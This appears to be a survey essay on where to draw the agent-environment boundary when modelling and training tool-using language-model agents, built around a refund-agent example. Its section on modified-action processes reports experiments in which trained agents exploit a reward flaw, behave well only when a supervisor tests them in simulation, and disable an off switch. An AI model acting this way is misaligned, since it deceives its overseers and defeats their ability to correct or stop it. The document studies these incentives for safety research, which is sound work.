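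The probability is 1 in the last two rows because the payment is itself the action, so setting it to "yes" trivially produces a payment. This doesn't mean that the larger agents are more powerful. To measure such an agent's influence, the modeller has to pick an outcome further downstream, such as whether the customer shops there again. Although the last two rows have the same probability, replacing the second agent with a stricter one changes the environment in the fourth row and the agent itself in the fifth.

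### How developers draw the line

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning have to pick one of these boundaries, because the training algorithm adjusts the agent but not the environment. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the AI company MiniMax on a family of models for coding, search and office work, treats the model as the policy. Everything outside the model's text generation is the environment, including the tools and the harness.

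An action is one completed output of the model. It may contain reasoning, a tool request, an instruction to edit the context, a message to a sub-agent, or several of these at once. The environment carries out what the output requests and returns an observation, and then a transition function produces the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

Here s is the state, which includes the contents of the context window, a is the output and o is the observation. The function f can be anything. It may append a tool result to the conversation, cut off the older half or rewrite the whole history. Training works the same way in each case, because each pair of state and output is a separate training example. MiniMax can therefore train the same model inside many harnesses, including ones it can reach only through an interface, without seeing their code.

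The sub-agents a model delegates to are also part of its environment. This would include a sub-agent that runs on a copy of the same model, although the same training run may change both copies. The sub-agent has its own context and harness and may call its own tools, so what one model uses as a tool can itself be an agent with its own boundary.

MiniMax's description of the decision problem uses whole outputs, but its training objective is a sum over tokens. These are compatible. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

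log π(output | context) = Σ log π(token | context, earlier tokens)

If every token in an output gets the same weight, making the output more likely is the same update as making each of its tokens more likely. MiniMax's method also multiplies each token's term by a capped ratio of the token's probabilities under the current and earlier policies. The update can therefore give some tokens more weight than others, even though the formal action is the whole output.

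*The MiniMax-M2 Series* presents this setup as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. This holds only if the state includes everything in the harness that affects what happens next. For example, a harness might count tool calls and stop the run after a hundred, without including the count in the model's context. Two runs with identical context windows can then continue differently because their counts differ, and the model observes only part of the state.

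A harness outside the agent's boundary still shapes the model that training produces. MiniMax penalizes badly formed tool requests and gives a bonus for finishing a task faster than a reference time. If the harness can run several tools in parallel, a model earns more of this bonus by requesting them together. The bonus would encourage this less in a harness that runs tools one after another. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, an arrow runs from the harness's mechanism to the model's decision rule while training continues.

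The latest model in the series, M2.7, also edits its own scaffold, or harness. The harness is still part of the environment under MiniMax's definition, but the model's outputs can now change how it will respond in later tasks. If the refund model could rewrite the shop's parser, one output could raise the success rate of all later requests from 90 to 99 per cent. An evaluator who measured only how each output affected the current customer's payment would miss this effect, even if she had placed the boundary carefully.

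Another way to reorganise the system is to give the model actions that aren't text. Most tool-using agents need a parser to find requests in the model's text, such as a sum between calculator tags. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove the parser in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*. A language model's final layer normally scores each token in its vocabulary, and they extend this layer to score a set of external actions as well.

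In one task, the model must sort numbers that it can't see. It starts in an ordinary language mode, where at any step it can write a token or choose a routing action such as "compare", which switches it to the comparison environment. There it can choose only among the operands A, B and C. After two choices, the environment returns the result as text and switches the model back to language. Each operand is a separate action, so an environment can in principle respond after each one. When a model instead writes a complete request between tags, no feedback can affect its choices until the request is finished.

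A pretrained model has never used these new actions and may ignore them. To encourage the model to use them, Yue and colleagues take a finished run and find a step where the model gave a high probability to the word that describes an environment, such as "calculate". They force the routing action at that step, let the model continue, and compare the rewards of the two runs. They write the forced choice as do(a = g), the same notation as for any other intervention. The algorithm learns from this comparison only when none of the ordinary runs on a problem has earned a positive reward. On Countdown, a task where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, they report a 26.3 per cent improvement over models restricted to text. The compared models differ in both their actions and their training method, so the figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the actions.

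For the refund agent, an action of this kind would prevent badly formed requests, because the model could choose only from a list of valid ones. If bad formatting causes half of the harness's losses, the effect of the model's choice on payments rises from 0.72 to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The other half, caused by timeouts, would remain, and the payment service would still be part of the environment. Yue and colleagues let the model address a tool directly, but the tool's own procedure still determines the result.

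### Values that depend on the boundary

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, finds that the central quantities in reinforcement learning theory depend on where the line is drawn, just as the effect of an action does. The most important is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less.

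Jiang starts from programs that learn to play video games, which usually shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. A modeller can assign this step to the environment, in which case the agent observes the small image, or to the agent, which then observes the full screen. The program does the same thing either way, but Q* generally differs.

A one-step example makes the difference precise. Two inputs, A and B, are equally frequent, and the only action earns a reward of 1 after A and 0 after B.

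- If the agent observes the inputs themselves, Q*(A) = 1 and Q*(B) = 0.
- If preprocessing in the environment replaces both inputs with the same signal s, Q*(s) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Suppose a learning program contains only one possible estimate, 0.5 for everything. This estimate is perfect under the second boundary. Under the first, it is wrong by 0.5 for each input, so its mean squared error is 0.25. A standard guarantee for such programs promises an expected reward of at least

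v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

where v* is the best attainable reward, C measures how well the data cover the available actions, ε is the error from learning and ε′ is the error of the best available estimate. In the example v* = 0.5, C = 1 and ε = 0. With the second boundary ε′ = 0, and the guarantee is 0.5. With the first, ε′ = 0.25 and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is useless because rewards are never negative. The program actually earns 0.5 on average in both cases, since it has only one action to take. Jiang shows that one can avoid the discrepancy by stating assumptions only in terms of averages over data that the program could really encounter, and derives guarantees for a common learning algorithm that are the same under every boundary.

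The optimal policy can change as well. In an extreme example from Jiang, a game ends with a prize that the player wins with probability p, which depends on earlier moves. He then rewrites the ending so that the player arrives in one of two states and must choose the matching action. A player who can't tell the states apart faces the original problem and should use the earlier moves to maximize p. A player who can tell them apart always wins, whatever p is, and so has no reason to play the earlier moves well. The less-informed player may therefore learn nothing from the other's demonstrations. A milder version of this problem could arise if the shop trained its model on the decisions of employees who could see each customer's order history, which the model can't see.

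The widest view of the state includes all randomness. For a computer game, the state would include the contents of the machine's memory and its random number generator, so the player's moves would determine everything that happens afterwards. Jiang calls this choice "boundary 0". In the refund model, it corresponds to observing the exogenous variables that decide whether the harness loses the request and whether the second agent approves it. If a payment is worth 1, a refund request is then worth 1 in 72 per cent of cases and 0 in the other 28 per cent. Merging these cases gives 0.72, just as merging A and B gives 0.5. The optimal agent at boundary 0 knows in advance how every random event will turn out, so it is a poor standard for judging a real agent.

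Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the boundary, and supports the list with examples and arguments, not with a single theorem. It includes:

- the value of each state or action, both under a fixed policy and under the optimal one
- the optimal policy itself and its expected reward
- the Bellman operators, which revise an estimate of a state's value using the estimated values of the states that follow
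- the Bellman error, the gap between an estimate and its revised version.

The expected total reward of a fixed policy, starting from the usual mix of initial situations, doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn. It can be estimated by running the system many times and averaging the total rewards, without deciding what counts as a state. This is why all five descriptions of the refund agent give the same figure of 57.6 per cent for the share of customers with damaged items who get a payment. The same is true of the behaviour of many learning algorithms, once the set of functions they choose from is fixed.

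More data may not reveal which description is right. Jiang proves that no algorithm can reliably tell from a finite sample whether a set of estimates contains the correct one. The proof compares a world where each outcome is a coin toss with one where each input has a fixed outcome, assigned at random beforehand. If no input occurs twice, data from the two worlds look identical. Similarly, the shop can tell from its logs that 28 per cent of refund requests fail, but if every customer's message is unique, it can't tell whether the failures are random or depend on some detail of each message.

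The meaning of "the same case" depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. An engineer could give the system the same prompt a thousand times, force it to request a refund each time, and find that about 720 of the requests are paid. She could also restore every server involved to the same saved state before each run, including its random number generators, and get the same outcome all thousand times. Both are valid ways to reset the system, but they measure the values of different states.

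### Frame-dependence and arbitrariness

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on choices of this kind. Under their definition, which comes largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to pursue them. They call the set of choices an observer needs to check these four conditions a reference frame, and they make one claim about each condition.

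1. **Individuality.** Nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. A person who feels their way with a stick could end at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Important properties of the agent can change with the boundary.
2. **Source of action.** In some cases, one plausible set of causal variables identifies an agent and another doesn't. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall, but to establish this an observer has to include the ball and its operator in the model.
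3. **Normativity.** One can describe almost any system as if it pursued a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
4. **Adaptivity.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which could count as adaptation. It also always gives the same output for the same input, so one could equally call it unchanging.

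The frozen language model that reads an updated tool description is an example of the fourth claim, because whether it counts as adapting depends on how the modeller treats the description.

Abel and colleagues support the first claim by citing Jiang's proposition about what finite data can verify, although his list of boundary-dependent quantities supports it more directly. For the second, they cite Kenton and colleagues' point that a variable's label depends on which other variables the model includes. If a model omits a utility, the utility's parents can be labelled as utilities instead, as in the mouse example, and if it omits a decision, the decision's children can be labelled as decisions. If the model omits the mouse's choice D, Algorithm 2 will label the mouse's position X as the decision, and the apparent effect of the mouse's choice doubles.

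Abel and colleagues repeatedly call these choices "arbitrary". Their examples support this if they mean only that the system's physical make-up doesn't settle which frame to use. But the word also suggests that no frame is better than another, which doesn't follow. Their claims require two *plausible* frames that disagree, so many other frames could still be implausible. For example, nobody would draw the refund agent's boundary to include the parser and the customer but exclude the model.

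Results from different frames can also be consistent with each other. If we know a train's speed, we can convert a passenger's walking speed relative to the carriage into their speed relative to the ground, and vice versa. Similarly, we can use the parser's success rate to convert the effect of the call into the effect of the model's output. A reported effect has a definite meaning if the analyst also states the boundary. These conversions can fail when the modeller has discarded information. For example, we can't recover 1 and 0 from the merged value of 0.5 without learning more about the inputs.

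A specific question leaves little freedom in where to draw the line. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model needs its output as a separate variable, because a causal model that starts at the tool call can't distinguish a bad decision from a bad parser. A regulator who wants to know how often customers with damaged items go unpaid can treat the deployment as one unit. The causal model of the mouse that omits D is bad for predicting what happens when the mouse changes its mind, because its only "decision" combines the mouse's choice with the effect of the ice.

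The argument for arbitrariness is stronger for goals than for boundaries, because people disagree about what makes a goal meaningful even when they agree on the question. But Abel and colleagues mention a possible principle: choose the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behaviour. If this works, the choice isn't arbitrary. They leave the comparison of such principles to future research, and they describe their case as philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

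### Choosing variables that support experiments

Some requirements apply whatever the question is. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be fully clear how to measure each variable and how to set it, because otherwise its causal relations to other variables are undefined. The refund model's output meets these requirements, since the harness can record it and an engineer can replace it with another text. "The model's wish to please the customer" does not meet them unless somebody specifies how to measure the wish and how to change it without changing anything else. The requirements also apply to mechanisms, such as the model's decision rule. The shop can measure this rule by running the model on many messages, but if it rents the model from a supplier, it may be able to change the rule only through the prompt.

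The possible values of a variable should cover every case without overlapping. "Refund or refuse" does not cover the case where the model asks a customer for a photograph of the damage. The modeller must either add a third value or record only the final answer when the conversation ends.

Variables should also be logically independent, so that fixing one never makes a value of another impossible. This rules out combining boundaries by putting both the tokens and the completed output into one graph, with arrows from the tokens to the output. The tokens are parts of the output rather than causes of it, so an experimenter who has fixed every token of a refund request can't also set the output to "refuse". The modeller has to choose one level of detail, or build two models and check that they agree.

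Even a variable that meets all these conditions can have an ambiguous intervention. The value D = refund groups together many different texts. Suppose that 80 per cent of the model's refund requests follow the required format exactly and the harness turns 98 per cent of these into calls. The other 20 per cent are loosely worded, and only 58 per cent of them become calls. The average is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9, as before. But the effect of do(D = refund) now depends on what the experimenter makes the model write:

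- with exact requests, 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784
- with loose requests, 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.464
- with the model's usual mixture, 0.72.

A test engineer who inserts the same neat request every time will report 0.784 and overestimate what the model's own requests achieve. She can avoid this by drawing the inserted texts from the model's real requests, or by splitting the value "refund" into two values, one for each kind of request. If the harness treated both kinds alike, there would be no ambiguity.

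Research on causal abstraction uses the same idea to test whether a simplified model is consistent with a more detailed one. A rule translates values in the detailed model into values in the simpler one. The simplification is consistent if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simpler model.

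The refund model without X and V has a single arrow from D to Y, with a 0.72 probability of payment after a request. It passes for interventions on D, provided that the mixture of texts is fixed. It can't be used to study the harness or the second agent, but its predictions about the output are correct. Suppose instead that the second agent also reads the customer's message, and that the modeller leaves the message out and estimates the probability from the shop's logs. She will use 0.801, but the correct probability for a forced request is 0.72. This simplified model fails, even though it has the same variables as the first.

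Simplifying a model can also hide an agent or change its apparent objective. Kenton and colleagues warn that the level of detail may affect whether their method finds agents. They discuss a design called actor-critic, in which one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, takes the action that the critic rates highest. The critic's own objective is to predict accurately. In a diagram that separates the two components but treats only the critic as an agent, the system wrongly appears to have no incentive to influence the reward. A diagram with two agents represents the system correctly, as does a coarser one that merges them into a single agent which chooses an action to get reward.

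A further criterion concerns change. Engineers will replace the retriever, the language model and the payment service at different times, and they would like to know which of their findings will still hold. Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, in *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, give a formal answer. They divide a system into two overlapping parts and call the overlap an interface if it meets three conditions:

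1. Components on the left depend only on the left part, which includes the interface.
2. Components on the right depend only on the right part, which also includes the interface.
3. Components in the interface depend only on one another.

If someone changes a mechanism on the right but not the interface, everything already established about the left side's current state remains true, and vice versa. An engineer can therefore check each side separately.

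Chakraborty and colleagues apply this to a language model that answers questions with retrieved documents. They put the components that search, rank the results and assemble the context on one side, and the model and a guard that checks its drafts on the other. The interface is a "port" that holds the finished context, which is all the model reads. They show, for example, that if the guard is changed to block every unsafe draft, none will get through, as long as the guard runs again after every step that can change the draft.

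Under their third condition, the context port may not depend on the component that assembles the context. This is awkward for ordinary software, so they treat each hand-over as an intervention from outside. In the original refund model, the call X separates the two sides in the intuitive sense, since V and Y depend on the customer, the retrieved text and the model only through X. But X depends on D, so it violates the third condition unless the modeller also treats sending the call as an intervention.

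With that adjustment, the finding that 80 per cent of calls lead to payments belongs to the right-hand side. It still holds with a new language model, a new retriever or a repaired parser, but not if the second agent also reads the customer's message, because information then bypasses the interface. In that version, 89 per cent of calls lead to payments when 80 per cent of those calls concern damaged items. If the shop switches to a model that requests refunds by tossing a coin, the rate falls to 80 per cent, although the second agent hasn't changed. To get a stable finding, the modeller has to add the message to the interface and report separate approval rates of 95 per cent for damaged items and 65 per cent for the rest.

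Retraining creates a dependence that the diagram of components doesn't show. Suppose the second agent becomes stricter and the shop retrains its language model, rewarding refund requests that lead to a payment and penalizing those that don't. The model may stop requesting refunds that the second agent is likely to reject. A finding about how often the model requests refunds would then no longer hold, even though the call is still the only connection between the two sides when a customer writes in. Chakraborty and colleagues treat a new policy as an intervention, so in their framework a policy doesn't change in response to changes elsewhere. They acknowledge as limitations that they assume fixed interfaces and that their logic has no probabilities.

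## When the executed action differs from the chosen one

In the refund example, a model that requests a refund for every customer produces refund calls for only 90 per cent of them, because the harness loses the other requests. A developer training the model can credit the reward either to the output the model chose or to the call that went out. This choice affects whether the model learns to allow for the harness or to behave as if it weren't there.

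### From output to execution

The harness first parses the model's output. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) writes this step as a function ψ, which maps the text to a valid action, or to ⊥ if the text has no valid reading. It counts ψ as part of the agent's policy. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead treats the whole generated tool call as the action, much as MiniMax does.

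After parsing, the harness can check the arguments, for example that the order number exists and that the amount doesn't exceed the price. If the permissions require approval, a person may accept the call, reject it or lower the amount. Even an approved call can fail at the payment service or succeed only in part, for example if the service sends the money without marking the order as refunded. A request for £60 may therefore end as no call at all, a payment of £40, or a payment of £60 that is missing from the shop's records.

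A failed call also affects what the model does next. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. In one run, a model made a wrong call and repeated it unchanged five times. The paper tests a harness that shows the model a diagnosis of the error but removes the failed call from its context. The model doesn't need the failed call if the diagnosis is enough to determine the fix, as with a missing argument, but some errors are hard to correct without it.

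### Modified-action decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the environment receives exactly the action the policy selects. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function,

P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that the system executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy, and the resulting distribution of executed actions the empirical policy. If P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s), the two are the same and the process is an ordinary one.

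For the refund agent, take the call as the executed action. The harness then has the function

P_A(refund | π, s) = 0.9 × π(refund | s)

P_A(none | π, s) = 1 − 0.9 × π(refund | s)

A virtual policy that always requests refunds becomes an empirical policy that makes refund calls 90 per cent of the time. The second agent remains part of the environment.

P_A can also represent a rule that forbids certain actions. Langlois and Everitt set the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scale up the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model chooses a refund with probability 0.5, a voucher with 0.3 and a refusal with 0.2. If the rule forbids refunds, the empirical policy assigns probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 to a voucher and 0.4 to a refusal. Yue and colleagues do the same calculation inside the model, whose final layer assigns probabilities only to the actions available at that moment.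 With the same underlying scores, the executed actions have the same probabilities as before, but the virtual and empirical policies no longer differ because the model can't choose a forbidden action.

The function takes the whole policy as input, not only the action selected in the current state. It can therefore represent a supervisor who first tests the policy on a simulated case and withdraws its permissions if it fails. It can also represent damaged motors, random exploration and errors from compressing a policy to fit on cheaper hardware.

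Kenton and colleagues redraw this process as a causal game in which each decision affects the state only through a second variable, the possibly overridden action. The refund model already has this form, with D as the decision and X as the action the harness executes. An arrow from the mechanism of X to the decision rule for D means that the agent adapts to the modifier. The original diagram had an arrow from the modifier to the policy, which could be misread to mean that the agent sees each modification before it acts. Kenton and colleagues' version also assumes that the agent optimises. An optimising agent will generally adapt to the modifier, but some of the learning algorithms that Langlois and Everitt study don't adapt.

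### What each learning objective takes into account

Reinforcement learning algorithms have several objectives. In an ordinary decision process, these objectives all lead to an optimal policy, but they can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

Suppose the support agent first chooses between sending a voucher, worth 0.75, and opening a refund case, in which it then requests a refund. A payment is worth 1, so a refund call is worth 0.8 on average, as before, but a request for one is worth only 0.72. The voucher is therefore better than opening a case. (These figures ignore discounting.)

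**Reward maximisation** compares whole policies by the total reward they earn. Evolution strategies, which vary a policy at random and keep the variants that do well, work this way. A policy meets this objective exactly when it is optimal with the modifications in place (Proposition 1), so the support agent would send the voucher.

**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. The values have to satisfy

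Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, R is the reward, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The policy picks the action with the highest value. The maximum assumes that the agent will get to carry out the best action at the next step. P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so by Proposition 2 the solution is the optimal policy for the same environment without modifications. The support agent values a refund case at 0.8, opens one every time, and earns 0.72.

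**Policy value** objectives replace the maximum with the value of the action the current policy takes next. When actions are modified, that action could be the one the policy selects or the one the system executes, and Langlois and Everitt analyse both. If the algorithm uses the selected action (virtual policy value), the agent behaves as if nothing modified its actions, as with Q-learning (Proposition 3). If it uses the executed action (empirical policy value), the values for any given policy are the true ones (Proposition 4). The agent then values the refund case at 0.72 and sends the voucher.

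Empirical policy value accounts for modifications at later steps, but an agent using it still chooses the current action as if the system were certain to execute it. There may also be no solution, meaning no policy that is the best response to its own values. In the paper's counterexample, action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the policy picks action 3 with certainty, the system executes action 2 instead. With γ = 0.9, action 3 is worth at least 2.8 under any policy that is less than certain to pick it, so the agent should pick it every time. But under a policy that always picks action 3, the system replaces the next choice with action 2, so action 3 is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and the agent should pick action 1.

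Langlois and Everitt also prove that Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa, an algorithm based on policy values, converge to these solutions where they exist, provided that every action is executed in every state infinitely often. If a filter blocks all refunds during training, the algorithm never observes what a refund leads to, and the guarantee doesn't apply. A developer therefore can't rely on Proposition 2 to predict how a system will value actions it never executed.

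An agent whose policy depends on P_A may also have reason to change how the modifications affect it. Langlois and Everitt distinguish an incentive to reach states where modifications are less restrictive from an incentive to choose a policy for its effect on the modification at the current step. Reward maximisation allows both incentives, empirical policy value allows only the first, and the other two objectives allow neither. A drawback of ignoring modifications is that the agent also won't avoid damage to itself.

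### Experiments in small environments

To test these predictions, Langlois and Everitt built an environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and with probability 0.1 it ends up in the other one. It can complete the task as intended, which earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

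Each algorithm was trained in 100 runs of ten million steps, and every run of the same algorithm ended with the same policy. The expected rewards in the last column follow from the environment's rules.

| Algorithm | Objective | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
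| Virtual Sarsa | virtual policy value | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | empirical policy value | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| UH-CMA-ES (an evolution strategy) | reward maximisation | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor, who stopped them whenever they reached reality. Empirical Sarsa learned that real tasks end badly and avoided them. It didn't learn to behave well in the simulation, because exploiting earns more reward there and its objective doesn't account for how this choice affects the supervisor's later decision. Only the evolution strategy learned to account for that effect, though it needed orders of magnitude more training data. An agent that always chose reality and did the task as intended would get a reward of 1.8, but none of the algorithms settled on this behavior.

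The evolution strategy received the most reward but behaved worst from the supervisor's point of view. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can tell from their behaviour that the reward function is flawed.

Two further tests used small grid worlds adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the path gave a small reward, but after the agent drank it, random actions replaced 90 per cent of the agent's own. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer would want an agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky, but no algorithm did both, because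 each either took account of modifications to its actions in both tests or ignored them in both.

These results are less clear than those from Simulation-Oversight. Some runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies in the off-switch world, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to a fixed learning rate. The paper's main text also reports 15 runs and 100 million training steps, but its appendix reports 10 runs and 10 million steps.

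A designer can get the desired behaviour in both worlds by choosing which action the algorithm records. If it records the action selected before the whisky takes effect, the random replacement becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the bottle. In the refund example, an algorithm that records the model's output learns that requesting a refund is worth 0.72, while one that records the call learns that a refund is worth 0.8. Whether the boundary is drawn at the output or at the call thus affects what the agent learns, as well as how an analyst describes it. Recording the selected action works only if the modification depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it can't account for a supervisor who tests the policy in other states.

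### Filters and overrides in later work

The 2021 experiments used environments with a few states and algorithms that mostly stored their values in a table. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that led to high reward. Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, in a single test where the system favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. The three arms gave rewards of 1, 0 and −1. REINFORCE ended with an expected reward of −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa, and 0.55 for the evolution strategy. Its policy differed from all the others, and Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work.

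MiniMax's set-up treats the harness and tools as part of the environment, which suggests that training should favour outputs that do well given the parser, the filters and the approval step. This is an inference from how the algorithm assigns credit, and the propositions don't establish it.

In research on robots and other control problems, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares the two placements of a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The developer can treat the filter as part of the environment or build it into the policy as a final layer. Under mild assumptions, the optimal values are the same either way. This doesn't contradict Proposition 2, because both versions take the filter into account, whereas Q-learning on executed actions leaves it out.

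Learning can still differ between the two versions. Suppose a filter caps refunds at £50, so that requests for £60 and £200 both become payments of £50. The two requests earn the same reward, and the reward gives no hint that £60 is closer to an allowed amount. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm computes how the executed amount changes with the requested one, and above the cap the answer is zero:

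d/da min(a, 50) = 0 for a > 50

The policy therefore gets no signal to lower the request. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic (the component that predicts rewards) has to learn this flat region from data, and its approximation may still have some slope there. In the experiments, aliasing, where different requested actions lead to the same executed action, did more harm when the filter was inside the policy. Adding a penalty for the distance between the requested and executed actions helps. With suitable corrections, placing the filter inside the policy worked as well as or better than placing it in the environment, also with corrections, in a range of environments.

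*Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding et al., 2026) deliberately modifies a language model's actions during training. It starts from GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those with above-average reward. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing. In one customer-service task, for example, the model has to guide a user through a step on the user's device, but it keeps trying to perform the step itself.

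When every attempt in a group fails, Chen and colleagues use copies of the same model, with access to the grading criteria, to find the step that went wrong, rewrite it, and check that the visible conversation alone could justify the rewrite. They also discard rewrites that the model would have been very unlikely to produce on its own. The run continues from the corrected step, and training reinforces that step instead of the mistake. They report that this beats ordinary reinforcement learning on five benchmarks. If the algorithm credited the original draft with the success that followed the rewrite, it would reinforce the mistake, and the model would come to depend on the correction.

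The distinction between virtual and empirical policies arises in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which trains a controller that can override a tool-using agent's next step. For training, the paper measures what happens after a single override if the original agent then finishes the task undisturbed. In use, the controller may intervene again at the next step, so the outcome may differ from the one measured. The measurements resemble virtual policy value, which also evaluates an action as if nothing will modify the later ones. To limit the mismatch, the controller hands the task back to the agent when it proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, without carrying out the third.

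Other tests examine how agents recover when someone intervenes mid-task. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), users revise their instructions while an agent is navigating websites. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late, apparently because they could reuse their earlier work, while smaller models did worse the later it came. A direct test of Langlois and Everitt's predictions would require training language models under different objectives with the same modifier, which none of these studies does.

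### Tools that can be called but not reliably operated

Langlois and Everitt's algorithms observe which action the system executed. A tool-using model may not have this information. If a payment service sends the money but its reply gets lost, the model receives a timeout error, just as it would if the request had never arrived.

Suppose the harness loses 50 of every 1,000 refund requests to timeouts, and the replies to a tenth of the 720 payments also go missing. The model then receives 122 timeouts, and in 72 of them the customer already has the money. If it retries every time and each retry has the usual 0.72 chance of payment, about 36 customers get a refund they would otherwise have missed and about 52 get paid twice. If it never retries, 50 requests remain unprocessed. A more capable model might predict more accurately which requests went through, but it can't be certain from the timeout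 alone.

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls a tool callable if an agent can find it and write a valid request. The tool is operable to the extent that its interface also provides what the agent needs to continue safely, recover from failures and check the outcome. An interface is ambiguous if two histories look the same through it but no next step is safe after both:

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A_safe(h) ∩ A_safe(h′) = ∅

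Here Γ(h) is what the agent sees after history h, and A_safe(h) is the set of next steps that the task's rules and safety requirements allow. By this definition, the refund timeout is ambiguous only if the agent has no safe alternative, such as asking an employee to check.

The interface can let the agent look up whether the payment went through, so that it can tell the two histories apart. Alternatively, the payment service can detect a repeated request and pay only once, which makes a retry safe even though the agent still doesn't know whether the first payment went through.

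In each comparison, Wang intervenes only on what the interface exposes or guarantees, keeping the task, underlying service, starting state, fault and language model the same. The test software injects faults at fixed points, such as just after a payment has gone through, and scores the result from the stored state, not the model's final message. Declining to act counts as correct if the task's rules call for it. The table pools results for the three models tested, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol.

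| What the better interface provides | Fault | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| a way to resume an interrupted call | the connection breaks | recovery up by 100 |
| a lasting record of the call's progress | the running program loses its state | recovery up by 100 |
| protection against repeating an effect | the reply goes missing after the effect | duplicate effects down by 56.9 |
| conditions checked before a change takes effect | data or permissions have changed | unsafe changes down by 50.0 |
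| a check of the final state | the tool reports the wrong outcome | wrong final claims down by 27.8 |

In a further comparison, the model searched for tools instead of having them all listed in its context. This used about 4,000 fewer tokens on average, and the right tool was no harder to find.

The two 100-point differences mostly confirm that the experiment worked as designed, since a model cannot resume a call through an interface that doesn't support resuming. The other results are more informative because the model's own behaviour could have made up for the weaker interface, and for final claims it sometimes did. Checking the final state reduced wrong claims by 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek but made no difference for GPT, which was already cautious about claiming success. GPT also gained less from protection against duplicate effects. In a separate test of partial completion,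 where the tool reported more work than it had done, the check improved the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points across 27 comparisons.

Wang repeated the main safety tests on a persistent SQLite database to check that the results didn't depend on the simulated service. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe changes, and the better ones produced none. Most of the evidence still comes from synthetic services, and Wang introduced the faults deliberately. To estimate how many double payments a better interface would prevent, a shop would also need to know how often its own payment service loses a reply.

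## Tool results, retrieved text and memory as causes of later decisions

Tool results such as timeouts, retrieved passages, and stored notes all affect a model's next output because the harness puts them into the context. In the refund model, the only such variable is the retrieved text K, which the agent's earlier actions don't affect. But many agents choose their own searches, so their earlier decisions affect some of the causes of their later ones.

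### The loop unrolled in time

A tool-using agent runs in a loop of output, tool, result and output again, but in the usual, acyclic kind of causal model the arrows can't form a loop. The modeller gets round this by giving each pass its own copy of the variables. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, do so for models that answer a question Q about an image I and can request enlarged crops of it:

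Tᵢ = f(I, Q, T₁ … Tᵢ₋₁, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Oᵢ = E(I, Tᵢ)

Answer = f(I, Q, T₁ … Tₙ, O₁ … Oₙ)

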